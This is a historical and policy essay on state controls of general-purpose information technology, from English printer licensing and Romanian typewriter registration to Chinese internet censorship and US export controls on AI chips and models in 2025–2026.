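# State controls on general-purpose information technology, from the printing press to AI chips

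## What was controlled, and how to judge whether it worked

A Romanian decree that took effect on 28 April 1983 required citizens to register their typewriters with the police. The stated purpose, according to Time's 1983 essay *The Last Page in the Typewriter*, was to stop people from typing anti-Communist leaflets. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce directed the AI developer Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes this as the first American export control on an AI model; earlier controls covered the chips used for training.

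Both measures are part of a long history of states trying to control general-purpose information technology, meaning tools for producing, copying, sending, receiving or protecting information that have many lawful uses besides the one a state fears. Governments have tried to control presses, typewriters, photocopiers, radios, encryption software and the internet. People who write about AI policy are interested in this history because AI chips and AI models seem in some ways to be the next such technologies. Both supporters and opponents of new controls cite it.

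An export control is a rule that goods, software or knowledge may go to foreigners only under a government licence or exemption. Such rules have long covered software and source code, as Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, so the American control of June 2026 was a first only in applying to a service that anyone could call over the internet at any moment. The Biden administration had already issued a rule in January 2025 covering the weights of the most advanced closed models (the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which let whoever has them run it). The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity*. The formal repeal came only in November 2026.

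### Why general-purpose tools are hard to control

A warship is easy to tell from a fishing boat, and hardly anyone except governments buys warships. But the same typewriter can type both invoices and leaflets, and an inspector can't tell from the machine or its sale which it will be used for.

American officials had the same difficulty with computer chips. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres but still allowed sales to commercial buyers. According to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the ban ended direct sales but did nothing about indirect ones, because shell companies helped the military evade it. The paper concludes that export controls cannot effectively reach China's military without also affecting its commercial industry.

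There are also many owners. A police force can watch a few dozen printing houses, but not everyone who has a radio. Copying is also easy, and gets easier with each generation of machine. A typist with carbon paper got a handful of copies from one pass, and a photocopier makes hundreds in an hour. Software costs almost nothing to copy, as does an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

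These difficulties do not always occur together. An AI chip serves lawful and unlawful customers equally well, so chip controls face the first difficulty that typewriter controls did. But nobody can copy an AI chip at home, and very few firms can make one. Much of the disagreement over AI controls is about how much those limits on production matter.

### The six control points

A control point is the stage at which a state intervenes. Six control points recur, the first of them stages in the life of a machine and the rest stages in the life of the message it carries.

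The earliest point at which a state can intervene is manufacture. Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, chip fabricators and the firms that package and test chips need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips if the US government has not approved or authorised the company that designed them (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The fabricator must start by presuming that the chip falls under the controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule narrowed the ways of rebutting this presumption. Manufacture is an attractive place to intervene when it is a chokepoint, a stage of supply with so few producers or carriers that a state can control everything that passes through it. The US rule works by licensing, under which the law forbids an activity unless an authority has permitted it beforehand.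 England applied licensing to its printers, with interruptions, between 1557 and 1695.

The next point of control is sale or export. From October 2022, the United States tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A state can also keep a product out of its own shops.

Typewriters are an example of control over possession. States usually control possession through registration, which requires owners to report a machine to the authorities, who may or may not have the power to refuse them. Romanian typewriter owners had to register every year and explain why they needed the machine, according to Associated Press' *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014). A rule on possession has to reach the installed base, the machines or copies already in users' hands when the rule takes effect. It can also help with attribution, which means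 identifying the machine or person that produced a text or message.

A state can control how a technology is used without restricting who owns it. In Soviet workplaces the First Department, the office that enforced secrecy rules and answered to the KGB, controlled who could use the photocopier. Under the November 2026 chip rule, a data centre abroad may lawfully own American chips, but it needs authorisation if it begins using them to supply more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed can fall under a new requirement because their owner has changed how they are used.

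States can control transmission by interfering with messages in transit, without restricting the machines themselves. The standard example is China's Great Firewall, which blocks selected foreign websites for users inside the country. States can also control reception by forbidding people to listen to foreign stations or by jamming, which means transmitting noise on a broadcaster's frequency so that receivers cannot make out the programme. The Soviet Union jammed Western stations during the Cold War.

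At each of these points people have practised circumvention, which means getting the forbidden result despite the control. Some forms became so common in the Soviet bloc that they got their own names. Samizdat was copying texts and passing them on privately without the censor's approval, magnitizdat was doing the same with home tape recordings, and tamizdat was publishing works abroad and smuggling them back in.

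### Four yardsticks

Asking whether a control worked is too vague, because at least four quantities matter and a control can do well on one and badly on another.

One measure of whether a control worked is the share of the targeted activity that it stopped. A count alone is not enough, because a hundred confiscated leaflets mean little without some idea of how many leaflets people typed and how many they would have typed without the rule.

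Another way to judge a control is by the delay it gained. A control that everyone eventually gets round may still have held back a movement or a rival for some years. This delay is hard to judge, as the American chip controls show. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that they worked reasonably well and seem to have blunted China's ability to maintain a frontier AI ecosystem. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the gap narrowed over three years under the same controls. They point out that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Both could be right. The gap could have shrunk even if the controls delayed China, because the delay is measured against where China would have stood without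 them, which nobody can observe. Traffic on a routing service also reflects price, not just capability.

Controls also burden lawful users. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls chip export controls a blunt instrument with a high potential for collateral damage, since they also stop sales for legitimate uses. The June 2026 directive was even blunter. It targeted foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that companies could lose service even where their American staff raised no export question. The order lasted eighteen days; Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export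 restrictions* (2026) reported its end on 30 June.

The last is the enforcement apparatus, meaning the people, files and inspections needed to enforce a rule. A contemporary account of Ceausescu's Romania, reproduced by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, describes a secret policeman with a permanent desk in virtually every business, in addition to the yearly typewriter inspection. Few states would want such a system or could staff it. The American export control bureau is near the other extreme. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, the analyst Jimmy Goodrich describes its enforcement capability as quite limited, and compares checking data centres without a baseline of where the chips are to looking for a needle in a haystack. A state can also make others pay for enforcement, as China does by requiring social media companies to hire censors.

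### Why the results are hard to measure

Police files omit both the leaflets that police never found, which count against the control, and the leaflets that people decided not to type, which count in its favour. The files record what officers found and what they wanted their superiors to believe, and officers with budgets to justify have reason to exaggerate both the danger and their own success.

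Regimes also rarely relied on one control at a time, which makes it very difficult to say what any single one achieved. Radio Romania International's *The Underground Press in Communist Romania* reports that samizdat never reached the intensity in Romania that it had in other communist countries. It attributes this to the most repressive political police in the bloc, and mentions typewriter registration as one of their measures. Typewriters were also missing from the shops, and the evidence does not show how much of the scarcity of samizdat was due to registration. Comparing the years before and after 1983 does not help much, because a CIA report, *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950* (1950), describes a decree that already required owners to register typewriters and copying machines. Sources even disagree about how often owners had to report to the police. The Associated Press has them registering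 once a year, while the caption to *Typewriters*, an exhibit at Romania's Sighet Memorial, a museum of the victims of communism, has them bringing the machines in twice a year for police to check the imprints against clandestine manifestos.

Evasion is hard to measure, but it can be estimated in China. Users there can get around the Great Firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), which carries their traffic through a server elsewhere. The political scientist Margaret Roberts, in her *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017), cites surveys in which only about 3 to 5 per cent of urban residents reported using one. People may lie to surveyors about this, so she checked the figure against location data from Twitter, which China blocks and Hong Kong at that time did not. About as many users regularly posted from mainland China as from Hong Kong, although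 the mainland had around a hundred times as many people online. Neither source quite isolates the effect of the Firewall, because some mainland users would have preferred Chinese services anyway. But the two sources have different weaknesses, and together they make it hard to believe that evasion was the norm.

### Preventing and deterring

People arguing over whether controls fail often confuse the aim of preventing every instance of an activity with the aim of deterring it, in the broad sense of making it rare, slow or frightening. A single smuggled book defeats the first aim but has little effect on the second.

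Roberts's account of Chinese censorship is the clearest description of a state pursuing the second aim. She divides the methods into fear (punishing speech), friction (making information hard to reach) and flooding (burying it under other material, including an estimated 448 million distracting posts a year by government workers). Fear falls mainly on journalists, activists and people with large followings. Everyone else meets friction and flooding, which make information take more time and effort to find. When researchers asked people who knew that the Firewall could be bypassed why they did not bypass it, many said they had no reason to, did not know how, or found it too much trouble, and very few said they were afraid. In one survey, only half of urban internet users knew that the Firewall existed.

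A control that acts as a tax on access has two weaknesses that matter for judging other controls. People with money, education and a strong motive will get around it, so the users who still have access are not a random sample. Demand for ways around it can also rise suddenly. When China abruptly blocked Instagram during the Hong Kong protests, use from the mainland fell, but Roberts and her co-author William Hobbs believe the block also prompted millions of VPN downloads, which gave users access to Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia.

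Whether deterrence is enough depends on how much harm one instance can do. A government that fears mass unrest can tolerate a few hundred dissidents who still get banned material. Deterrence is much less useful against a single catastrophic act, especially if the most determined actors are the ones who get through. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* applies this reasoning to chips. Export controls may deny a rival the economy-wide benefits of AI, which require widespread use of computing power, but if frontier AI is a kind of weapon, they are unlikely to stop an adversary from using it.

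### How the precedents enter the argument over AI

Opponents of controls on AI usually cite the Crypto Wars first, the dispute of the 1990s in which the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Woodward and Rogoyski give the common reading, that cryptographic knowledge spread through academic publication and open-source software, industry pushed back, and Washington had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000. If controls struggle against anything that people can copy for free, they should struggle against published model weights, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that such weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already noted that AI and cryptography both run on general-purpose hardware, consist of immaterial algorithms and have a very wide range of legitimate applications.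 *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) reports the researcher Flynn's argument that people would evade export controls on general-purpose models in the same way that they pirate software. Another objection is that denying access drives customers away. Graylin and Rosenwasser raise it about the June 2026 directive, and Woodward and Rogoyski about satellite navigation, where the possibility that Washington might withhold GPS was enough to push Europe, Russia and China into paying for their own systems.

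Defenders mostly reply that this is the wrong precedent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) looks instead to weapons of mass destruction, where governments controlled physical inputs such as enriched uranium and plutonium, and credits export controls with helping to make catastrophes rare. The corresponding input for AI is compute, the processing power used to train and run models, which comes mainly from specialised chips made by a concentrated industry. The paper cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute behind a model and its score on standard benchmarks. Some of the critics agree about the focus on hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes moving governance there, and Flynn recommended that the United States consider hardware controls. On this view, circumvention is a reason to extend a control rather than abandon it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS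 Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) uses that reasoning to justify the new limits on renting out chips from third countries. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a more ambitious proposal to require a licence for access to large amounts of compute, but cautions that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. It also reports serious doubts about how well the United States has targeted and enforced its existing chip controls.

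## Licensing printers in England, 1557 to 1695

In Tudor England the printing trade was small enough for a government to watch. London had 21 printers with 53 presses in 1586, and hardly anyone printed elsewhere in the country. A hand press was bulky, type was expensive, and the work took several trained men. These conditions helped the crown, and later Parliament, control who could print and what they could print from 1557 to 1695, with gaps. For much of that time they left enforcement to the trade's own guild, whose members profited from the rules.

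### The Stationers' Company and its monopoly

In 1557 Queen Mary gave a royal charter to the Stationers' Company, a guild that London's scribes, bookbinders and booksellers had formed in 1403. From then on, only Company members and holders of a royal licence could print anything for sale in England. The Company's officers could search for unlicensed books and, according to *The Records of the Worshipful Company of Stationers*, destroy or appropriate them. They could also imprison offenders for up to three months without trial and fine them £5, which the Company split with the crown.

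A member of the Stationers' Company who wanted to print a book got permission from the Company's wardens and entered the title in its register, after which no other member could print it. This "stationers' copyright" had no time limit, and authors could not hold it because they were not members. Approval of a book's contents was separate. Elizabeth I assigned it to a church commission in 1559, and in practice it fell mainly to the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London.

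*Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557* (Deazley 2008) gives reasons to doubt the view, held by many historians, that the crown granted the guild a monopoly in exchange for censorship. Mary's preamble does support that view, since in it she condemned seditious and heretical books and promised a remedy. But the guild had been asking for a charter since at least 1542. A year after granting it, Mary still had to issue a proclamation against heretical books, some of them printed secretly in England. The Protestant Elizabeth then confirmed the charter with its commitment to Catholic doctrine intact, which would be strange if she thought of it mainly as a tool for religious censorship.

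Few early books went to a licenser. Deazley reports the bibliographer W. W. Greg's count of about fifty licences among the 1,600 titles entered from 1557 to 1571. Elizabeth's government usually suppressed books after publication, by a proclamation against the particular book or under the treason laws.

### The Star Chamber decrees of 1586 and 1637

By the 1580s the government had reason to tighten the rules. Catholic and Puritan writers were attacking Elizabeth's church settlement in print, and publishers were neglecting the register. They entered only 30 works in 1585–86, compared with a yearly average of 147 between 1576 and 1640.

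The Company's leaders wanted tighter rules for their own reasons. Elizabeth had given a few stationers patents, exclusive rights to print whole classes of book such as Bibles, law books, almanacs and school ABCs. *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586* (Deazley, 2008) describes the revolt that followed. Robert Bourne, a printer without a patent, complained that he had almost nothing left to print but ballads and toys. John Wolfe printed the patentees' books anyway and argued that anyone could print any lawful book, whatever the Queen commanded. He went to prison in 1582. The following year he admitted his error in return for membership of the Company and a share in one of the patents he had attacked.

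In May 1586 the Company petitioned the Privy Council to keep the patents. It argued that heresy and treason would spread if everyone could print, "whereas if onlie knowne men doo prynte this inconvenience is avoided". Seven weeks later the Star Chamber, a royal court of privy councillors and judges, issued a decree requiring everyone with a press to register it with the Company. Nobody could set up a press outside London except at Oxford and Cambridge, or start a new one in London until the Archbishop and the Bishop thought the number of printers had fallen far enough. When the Company's wardens found an illegal press, they could have it sawn up or melted down and return the pieces to its owner.

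The 1586 decree did not specify a number of printers. In 1615 the Company limited London to nineteen printers plus three who held royal patents, and in 1637 the Star Chamber set the number at twenty and named them. The 1637 decree, which survives in Rushworth (*The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*), allowed each master printer two presses, or three if he had been Master or Upper Warden of the Company. The legal maximum in London was therefore between forty and sixty presses, excluding those of the King's printers. Each master had to give a bond of £300 not to print unlicensed books. Carpenters, smiths and typefounders had to tell the Company whom they were making equipment for, an early form of control over manufacture. Every book had to carry the names of its printer and author.

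The decree also required masters to give work to unemployed journeymen, trained printers who had no shop of their own. The court blamed much of the "secret Printing in Corners" on their lack of work. But the limit on master printers was one reason so few journeymen could set up shop legally, so the court was partly addressing a problem its own policy had caused.

Licensers now had to keep a copy of each book they approved, so that any later changes to the text could be detected. Such changes had been at issue in the case of William Prynne, a Puritan lawyer whose attack on the theatre, *Histrio-Mastix*, had appeared in 1632 with a licenser's approval. The court took one passage as an insult to the Queen, and the licenser claimed that someone had altered the text after he passed it. The court fined Prynne £1,000 and had his ears cropped.

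### How printers got round the rules

Printers divided the work on dangerous books. In the 1620s one shop printed five sheets of a forbidden history and another printed the sixth, so that a search of either would not find the whole book. They also gave false places of printing, as with Prynne's *Newes from Ipswich*, which came from a London press. Investigators sometimes traced a book through its type. In one case the evidence included an ornamental capital C that no other London printer was known to use, which looked like a pope's head from one side and an army from the other. Three printers lost their places as masters over that book and others.

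The guild's own members were a greater weakness. In 1621 the printer Nicholas Okes produced two impressions of 3,000 copies each of an unlicensed satire, *Wither's Motto*. One witness testified that Okes had said the Master of the Company promised to get him released if he was arrested. Another testified that a warden had kept selling the book and asked for more copies. These men had reason to shift the blame, but such conduct was not unusual. Barnard, in *The Cambridge History of the Book in Britain*, reports that Company officials impounded books to sell them, and judges censorship in the period to have been "ad hoc, inconsistent, opportunistic and usually ineffective".

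The Stationers' Company had a much stronger motive to pursue piracy, which cost its members money, than to pursue heretical books, which sold well. Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637* (2008) cites the view that all but two of the decree's provisions served the London stationers' monopolies. Harvey's work on the legal history of these measures likewise concludes that they had little effect on content but a large effect on the industry.

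The historian Cyndia Clegg estimates that fewer than 1 per cent of the books published between 1603 and 1625 were the subject of any attempt to suppress them or punish their makers. This could mean either that the authorities rarely interfered or that writers and printers were careful to avoid trouble, so the figure does not settle how much the system stopped.

### What happened when the system collapsed in 1641

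In July 1641 the Long Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, and the court's 1637 decree lost its force. Newsbooks, weekly forerunners of newspapers, began to carry domestic news that November. The London bookseller George Thomason, who tried to collect everything published, kept roughly 700 items from 1641 and about 2,000 from 1642.

Those counts exaggerate the change somewhat. Thomason began collecting seriously only in late 1640, and many of the new titles were a sheet or two long, so the number of titles grew faster than the amount of printing. Small pamphlets were also the most likely to be thrown away. The Company's register cannot replace these counts, because Greg estimated that it contains only 60 to 70 per cent of the books printed in London between 1576 and 1640. The number of printers also suggests that printing grew. In 1649 the government took bonds from about sixty printers,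 whereas the limit in 1637 had been twenty. The sixty included a few in Oxford and Cambridge, and the list was incomplete.

Parliament restored licensing in June 1643, less than two years after abolishing the Star Chamber, and John Milton wrote *Areopagitica* against the new order the following year. Parliament passed more laws in 1647 and 1649. According to a historical essay from Gale, only two newsbooks remained after Oliver Cromwell suppressed unlicensed ones in 1655. A government with an army could evidently suppress a few publications that had to appear every week, but one-off pamphlets were much harder to catch.

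### The Licensing Act and Roger L'Estrange

After Charles II returned to the throne in 1660, he wanted the old controls back, this time by Act of Parliament. The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* restored most of the 1637 decree. Judges licensed law books, secretaries of state licensed history and politics, heralds licensed heraldry, and the Archbishop and the Bishop of London licensed nearly everything else, apart from what the universities approved for their own presses. The Act again allowed only twenty master printers, with at most two or three presses each, and brought back the £300 bond.

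London already had sixty or seventy master printers, according to Child, a historian of the trade. Parliament let their shops stay open but barred new masters until "death or otherwise" had reduced the number to twenty, which might take decades. It also made exceptions, including one for one printer, John Streater, who could carry on as if the Act "had never beene made". He had recently joined a petition to free the printers from the Stationers' Company.

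The Company kept its power to search, but now shared it with royal messengers acting on warrants from the King or a secretary of state. Roger L'Estrange, a royalist pamphleteer who became Surveyor of the Press in August 1663, pressed hardest for this change. *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley 2008) quotes his argument that the law left the stationers "to Prosecute their own Agents, and to Punish Themselves". He claimed that they had let some 30,000 copies of banned farewell sermons go on sale, but he was seeking the job of policing the stationers at the time, so the figure is probably too high. The job came with a monopoly on publishing news-sheets and playbills, among other things.

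### The case of John Twyn

John Twyn had a small shop with two presses in Cloth Fair, near Smithfield. In 1663 he was printing *A Treatise of the Execution of Justice*, a pamphlet that justified killing the King. His apprentice, Joseph Walker, later said that Twyn set some of the type himself, corrected the proofs and printed the sheets at night.

L'Estrange and his searchers came to the house before the job was finished. By the time they got in, someone had broken up all but one corner of the type and thrown the printed sheets down some stairs, but enough remained to identify the text. At his trial in February 1664, Twyn said that a bookseller's widow, Mrs Calvert, had sent her maid with the manuscript and forty shillings on account, and that he had not known what the manuscript contained.

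The Licensing Act allowed no punishment of "Life or Limb", so the crown charged him with treason. A jury that included two booksellers and two printers found him guilty, and he was executed at Tyburn. In the same proceedings, the printer Simon Dover and the bookseller Thomas Brewster were tried over other pamphlets. Brewster argued that booksellers did not read what they sold. The court fined each man 100 marks, stood them both in the pillory and kept them in prison at the King's pleasure.

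Licensing gave L'Estrange a reason to search Twyn's house, but the conviction depended on an informer inside the shop and on treason law, which did not require a licensing system. Catching one man with two presses also took a great deal of effort.

The Act did much less to reduce the number of printers. By 1668 the number of master printers in London had fallen to 35, but Child attributes the fall partly to the plague of 1665 and partly to the Great Fire of 1666. The remaining shops also exceeded the Act's limits. A survey that July found that James Fletcher, a printer who had sat on Twyn's jury, had five presses, two more than any master could keep without special leave. New printers kept setting up shop every year. L'Estrange himself recognized that poverty drove much illegal printing, and wrote that printers without lawful work had to "play the knaves in corners, or want bread".

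### Government without a licensing law, 1679 to 1685

The Act lapsed in 1679, during the struggle over whether Charles's Catholic brother James should succeed him, and unlicensed newspapers appeared within months. In May 1680 Charles issued a proclamation on his own authority ordering the suppression of all unlicensed newsbooks. The courts also acted against the book trade, and that year the bookseller Francis Smith published an account of his treatment by George Jeffreys, the senior judge of the City of London, who later became notorious for his severity. James II's Parliament revived the Act in 1685.

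The government had therefore already spent six years pursuing printers without the Licensing Act. Some of the people who let the Act lapse in 1695 could remember that the crown had still been able to act against printers in those years.

### Why Parliament let the Act die

The Licensing Act of 1662 needed renewing every few years. In January 1695 a Commons committee proposed renewing it, but on 11 February the House rejected the proposal without a division. The Lords then added the Act to a bill renewing other expiring laws. The Commons sent them a list of objections, which the MP Edward Clarke delivered, and on 18 April the Lords gave way. The Act expired in May.

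Clarke was a close friend of the philosopher John Locke, who had complained to him about the Act in 1693 and written a long criticism of it in 1694. Locke defended the "liberty to print" and argued that anyone who printed sedition could answer for it under the common law. But Deazley finds that he directed most of his anger at the Stationers, whom he thought lazy and ignorant. He complained that their monopoly of the Latin classics led to bad editions at excessive prices, and he found it absurd that anyone should own the right to print authors who had died before printing existed. He proposed that rights bought from living authors should expire after perhaps fifty or seventy years.

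The Commons' reasons were similar. They mentioned the "great Oppression" that a new licenser might bring, but most of their points concerned restraint of trade and the Company's abuse of its position. The historian J. P. Kenyon concludes that these grievances, rather than an abstract love of freedom, persuaded the House. The two chambers also quarrelled. Clarke told Locke that the Commons would refuse the Lords' amendment partly because the Act imposed fines, and the Commons held that only they could start a bill that raised money.

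The commercial explanation seems mostly right, but it leaves out the Commons' first objection, that the Act had "in no wise answered the end for which it was made". If MPs had believed that licensing was preventing rebellion, they might have tolerated high prices for classical authors such as Cicero. They had little reason to believe it after thirty years of secret presses and oversized shops, despite L'Estrange's efforts to suppress them, and they thought the common law could deal with sedition. Liberty of the press was also part of the argument, and MPs gave up very little by accepting the case for it.

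Locke probably overstated the Company's responsibility for the price of books. Barnard points out that Continental printers had cheaper paper and a much larger market, so their books would have cost less anyway. But the monopoly and the import rules kept English readers from taking full advantage of the lower prices. Smugglers sold Dutch Bibles and foreign school books below the English price, a trade that Barnard calls impossible to police effectively.

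### Libel trials, a copyright law and a tax

Printers no longer needed a licenser's approval or a place on a list. Three new London newspapers, the *Flying Post*, the *Post Boy* and the *Post Man*, began in 1695, each appearing three times a week. The *Daily Courant*, England's first daily, followed in 1702. Printing spread to towns where it had been illegal for a century, and Norwich and Bristol had newspapers by about 1702. Historians estimate the Bristol date by counting back from the earliest surviving copy of its *Post-Boy*, number 91, from August 1704.

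Ministers and bishops tried several times to bring licensing back, including through a bill that the Archbishop of Canterbury planned in 1702. When these efforts failed, the government relied more on prosecution for seditious libel, the crime of publishing something that brought the government into contempt. Truth was no defence, and judges generally told juries to decide only whether the accused had published the words. Daniel Defoe stood in the pillory for seditious libel in 1703. The next year a jury convicted the journalist John Tutchin after Chief Justice Holt told the jurors that no government could survive if people were free to give the public a bad opinion of it. Tutchin escaped punishment because of a technical error in the proceedings.

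The stationers asked Parliament for a new monopoly, but the Statute of Anne of 1710 gave them weaker protection. It gave authors the first claim to copyright, limited the term for new books to fourteen years, with another fourteen if the author was still alive, and did not require political approval. This ended the arrangement in which publishers' property and state censorship depended on the same register.

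In 1712, after Queen Anne had complained about scandalous papers, Parliament put a stamp duty on newspapers of a halfpenny a copy for a half sheet and a penny for a whole one. The duty doubled the price of *The Spectator*, and some papers closed. Other publishers padded their papers to six pages, because a publication of more than one sheet counted as a pamphlet and was taxed by the edition instead of by the copy. Parliament did not close this loophole until 1725. The tax raised money, but it also made news harder for poorer readers to afford, a form of control that Roberts, writing about China, calls friction.

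The English state still tried to control the press after licensing ended in 1695. Its messengers kept searching printers' houses under general warrants, which named no particular suspect, until the courts ruled against these warrants in the 1760s. But the end of licensing weakened the state's control. A licenser could stop a book simply by not approving it, whereas a prosecutor had to find the author or printer and bring a case to a jury, usually after the public had read the work. The government also lost its limit on the number of presses, and with it any prospect of returning the trade to a size it could monitor.

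## Romania's typewriter registration

After 1695 no English official had a list of everyone who owned a press. Communist Romania tried to keep such a list for typewriters, which were cheaper and far more numerous than presses and often kept in homes. The registration rule existed before Nicolae Ceausescu took power in 1965, although Western accounts tend to attribute it to him and date it to a decree of 1983. That decree, issued six years before his rule ended, seems to have renewed and tightened the rule.

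### The decree of July 1950

In July 1950, two and a half years after abolishing the monarchy, Romania's communist government ordered owners of typewriters and duplicating machines to register them with the militia, as the police were called. According to a CIA report on the decree, the government meant to use the register to take machines away from people it did not trust. It hoped this would stop clandestine leaflets, which attacked the government and called for sabotage, and the insulting letters that party and government officials kept receiving.

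The CIA marked this one-page report "unevaluated", meaning it passed on a source's information without judging it. The report is still good enough evidence that the decree existed, since a government can't secretly order the public to register typewriters, but it is weaker evidence of the ministers' intentions.

A Romanian family's experience also shows that registration was required before 1983. In *How the secret police tracked my childhood*, the poet Carmen Bugan recalls that her parents bought two typewriters in the early 1980s and registered only one with the police. Her father, Ion, was in prison from March 1983 until February 1988, and the new decree took effect in April 1983. His second typewriter must therefore have been illegal under an older rule, either the 1950 decree or a later rule that replaced it.

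The stated purpose in 1983, to stop people from typing anti-Communist leaflets, was almost the same as the one the CIA's source gave in 1950. Three decades of registration had probably not stopped the leaflets, since the government would otherwise have had little reason to act again. It may also have acted because people had stopped obeying the earlier rules, or to frighten them, but in either case it was still worried about leaflets.

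### The decree of 1983

Historians usually cite the new rule as Decree 98/1983. The Eighth Hungarian Tribe (1983), a monthly magazine published by Hungarian émigrés in Pennsylvania, reported that Ceausescu announced it in the first week of April. By 18 April, RFE/RL's *Situation Report* (1983), a research bulletin from the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe, carried an item on new restrictions on typewriters and copying machines. If the early April date for the announcement is right, and the decree took effect on 28 April as Time reported, owners had about three weeks' notice.

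Time described the decree as requiring all citizens to register their typewriters, but the decree also let the police refuse registration. According to the émigré magazine, owners had to take their typewriters to the local police station, where officers recorded and "fingerprinted" them, apparently by taking a sample of the type that they could later compare with a leaflet. The police gave people they considered loyal a permit to own and use the machine, and confiscated everyone else's without compensation. The magazine also quoted an American newspaper, the *Orlando Sentinel*, which reported on 15 April that Romania was banning typewriters for citizens who posed a "danger to public order or state security".

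This made the decree closer to licensing than to a simple duty to report. The ground for refusal was very broad, because a person could be a danger to public order without ever having typed anything illegal. To decide in advance who might misuse a typewriter, a police officer had to know about the owner rather than the machine, and in Romania that knowledge came mainly from the files of the Securitate, Ceausescu's secret police.

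The émigré magazine was hostile to the regime and campaigned for the Hungarians of Transylvania, who it believed were facing genocide. Its description of the procedure is still credible, because the Sighet museum and the Associated Press also describe owners taking their machines to the police. Its story about Ilona Bartha, an 84-year-old widow in Cluj whom it called the decree's first known victim there, is more doubtful. Her late husband, a freelance journalist, had left a big old typewriter in the attic of a house she now shared with five other families. She went to the police station to report it, and the officer told her to bring it in. She said it was too heavy and that the police could fetch it and keep it. According to the magazine, the police took the typewriter a week later and arrested her for owning an unregistered machine, and she got three months in jail.

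The magazine gave no source for this. On the same page it told a story about a girl in a mental institution and admitted that it would probably never find out who she was. The Bartha story may still be true, since a careless officer in such a system could easily treat a woman who came to report a machine as someone who had failed to register it. But a single case doesn't show how often the police jailed harmless owners.

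The decree's routine burdens are easier to establish. Owners had to carry their typewriters to the police station at least once a year and explain why they needed them. An office typewriter weighs well over ten kilograms. Owners also risked losing the machine without payment if an officer distrusted them. Even before the 1983 decree, officers repeatedly visited the Bugans to check their registered typewriter.

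### Ion Bugan's two typewriters

Ion Bugan repaired radios and televisions in the village of Draganesti, in eastern Romania. The Securitate had known him since 1961, when he and some friends were complaining in a bar about taxes and collective farms and planned to hijack a domestic flight to leave the country. One of the friends was an informer. Bugan was sentenced to eight years of hard labour and released under an amnesty in 1964. The following year he and another man tried to cross from Bulgaria into Turkey, but guards shot at them and caught them about 400 metres from the border. He was imprisoned until January 1969.

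By 1981 he and his wife, Mioara, were working in a grocer's shop that had few groceries. They bought the two typewriters and began typing leaflets about shortages and human rights abuses at night, while their daughters slept. Then they drove around the country putting the leaflets in letterboxes. They used the unregistered machine and hid it by burying it in the garden, which is why their daughter called her memoir *Burying the Typewriter*.

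The police suspected the family and kept coming to compare the type of the registered machine with the letters people had received. The type could not match because the Bugans had typed the letters on their other, unregistered machine. The police had the right man, probably because of his record, but the register led them to the wrong typewriter. The case also shows that the control on possession had a gap at the point of sale, since someone could buy a typewriter without the police learning about it.

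On 10 March 1983 Ion Bugan drove through the centre of Bucharest with placards fixed to the roof of his Dacia, demanding human rights and calling for Ceausescu to stand trial as a torturer. He blew a whistle and threw leaflets out of the window. Because he protested openly, the police did not need to trace the leaflets to him.

He broke the registration rule by keeping the second typewriter, but he was sentenced to ten years of hard labour for "propaganda against the socialist regime", a crime under article 166 of the penal code that carried a far heavier penalty than any typewriter offence. Writers sometimes use his story to illustrate the 1983 decree, but it did not apply to his case because it took effect seven weeks after his protest. In 1664 the crown similarly used a treason law to punish John Twyn, whom it could also have charged with unlicensed printing.

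Carmen Bugan was twelve in 1983, and she knows much of this from her parents. Nothing in her account suggests that the police found the second machine before the protest.

### The Securitate's informers and files

In the 1980s the Securitate put about 250,000 people under surveillance, or roughly one Romanian in ninety. It opened 45,000 new cases in 1989. *Romania’s feared secret police spied on one-quarter million people in the 1980s* reports these figures from the council that now holds the Securitate's archives. About a fifth of the new files were complex operations, in which officers opened people's post, bugged their telephones and followed them in the street. In 6,000 cases officers used what they had learned to recruit the person they were watching. Some of the Securitate's informers were as young as nine.

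The council also counted surveillance operations by how they ended. About 80,000 stopped after officers took action, such as a warning or an arrest. The Securitate closed another 30,000 because it found only trivial things, such as complaints about work or food rationing, and 10,000 because the suspicion proved groundless or the person had left the country. Together these operations amount to less than half the number of people under surveillance, and the council says an exact total is impossible because some files disappeared in December 1989. The figures still suggest that the Securitate used warnings and arrests much more often than formal political trials.

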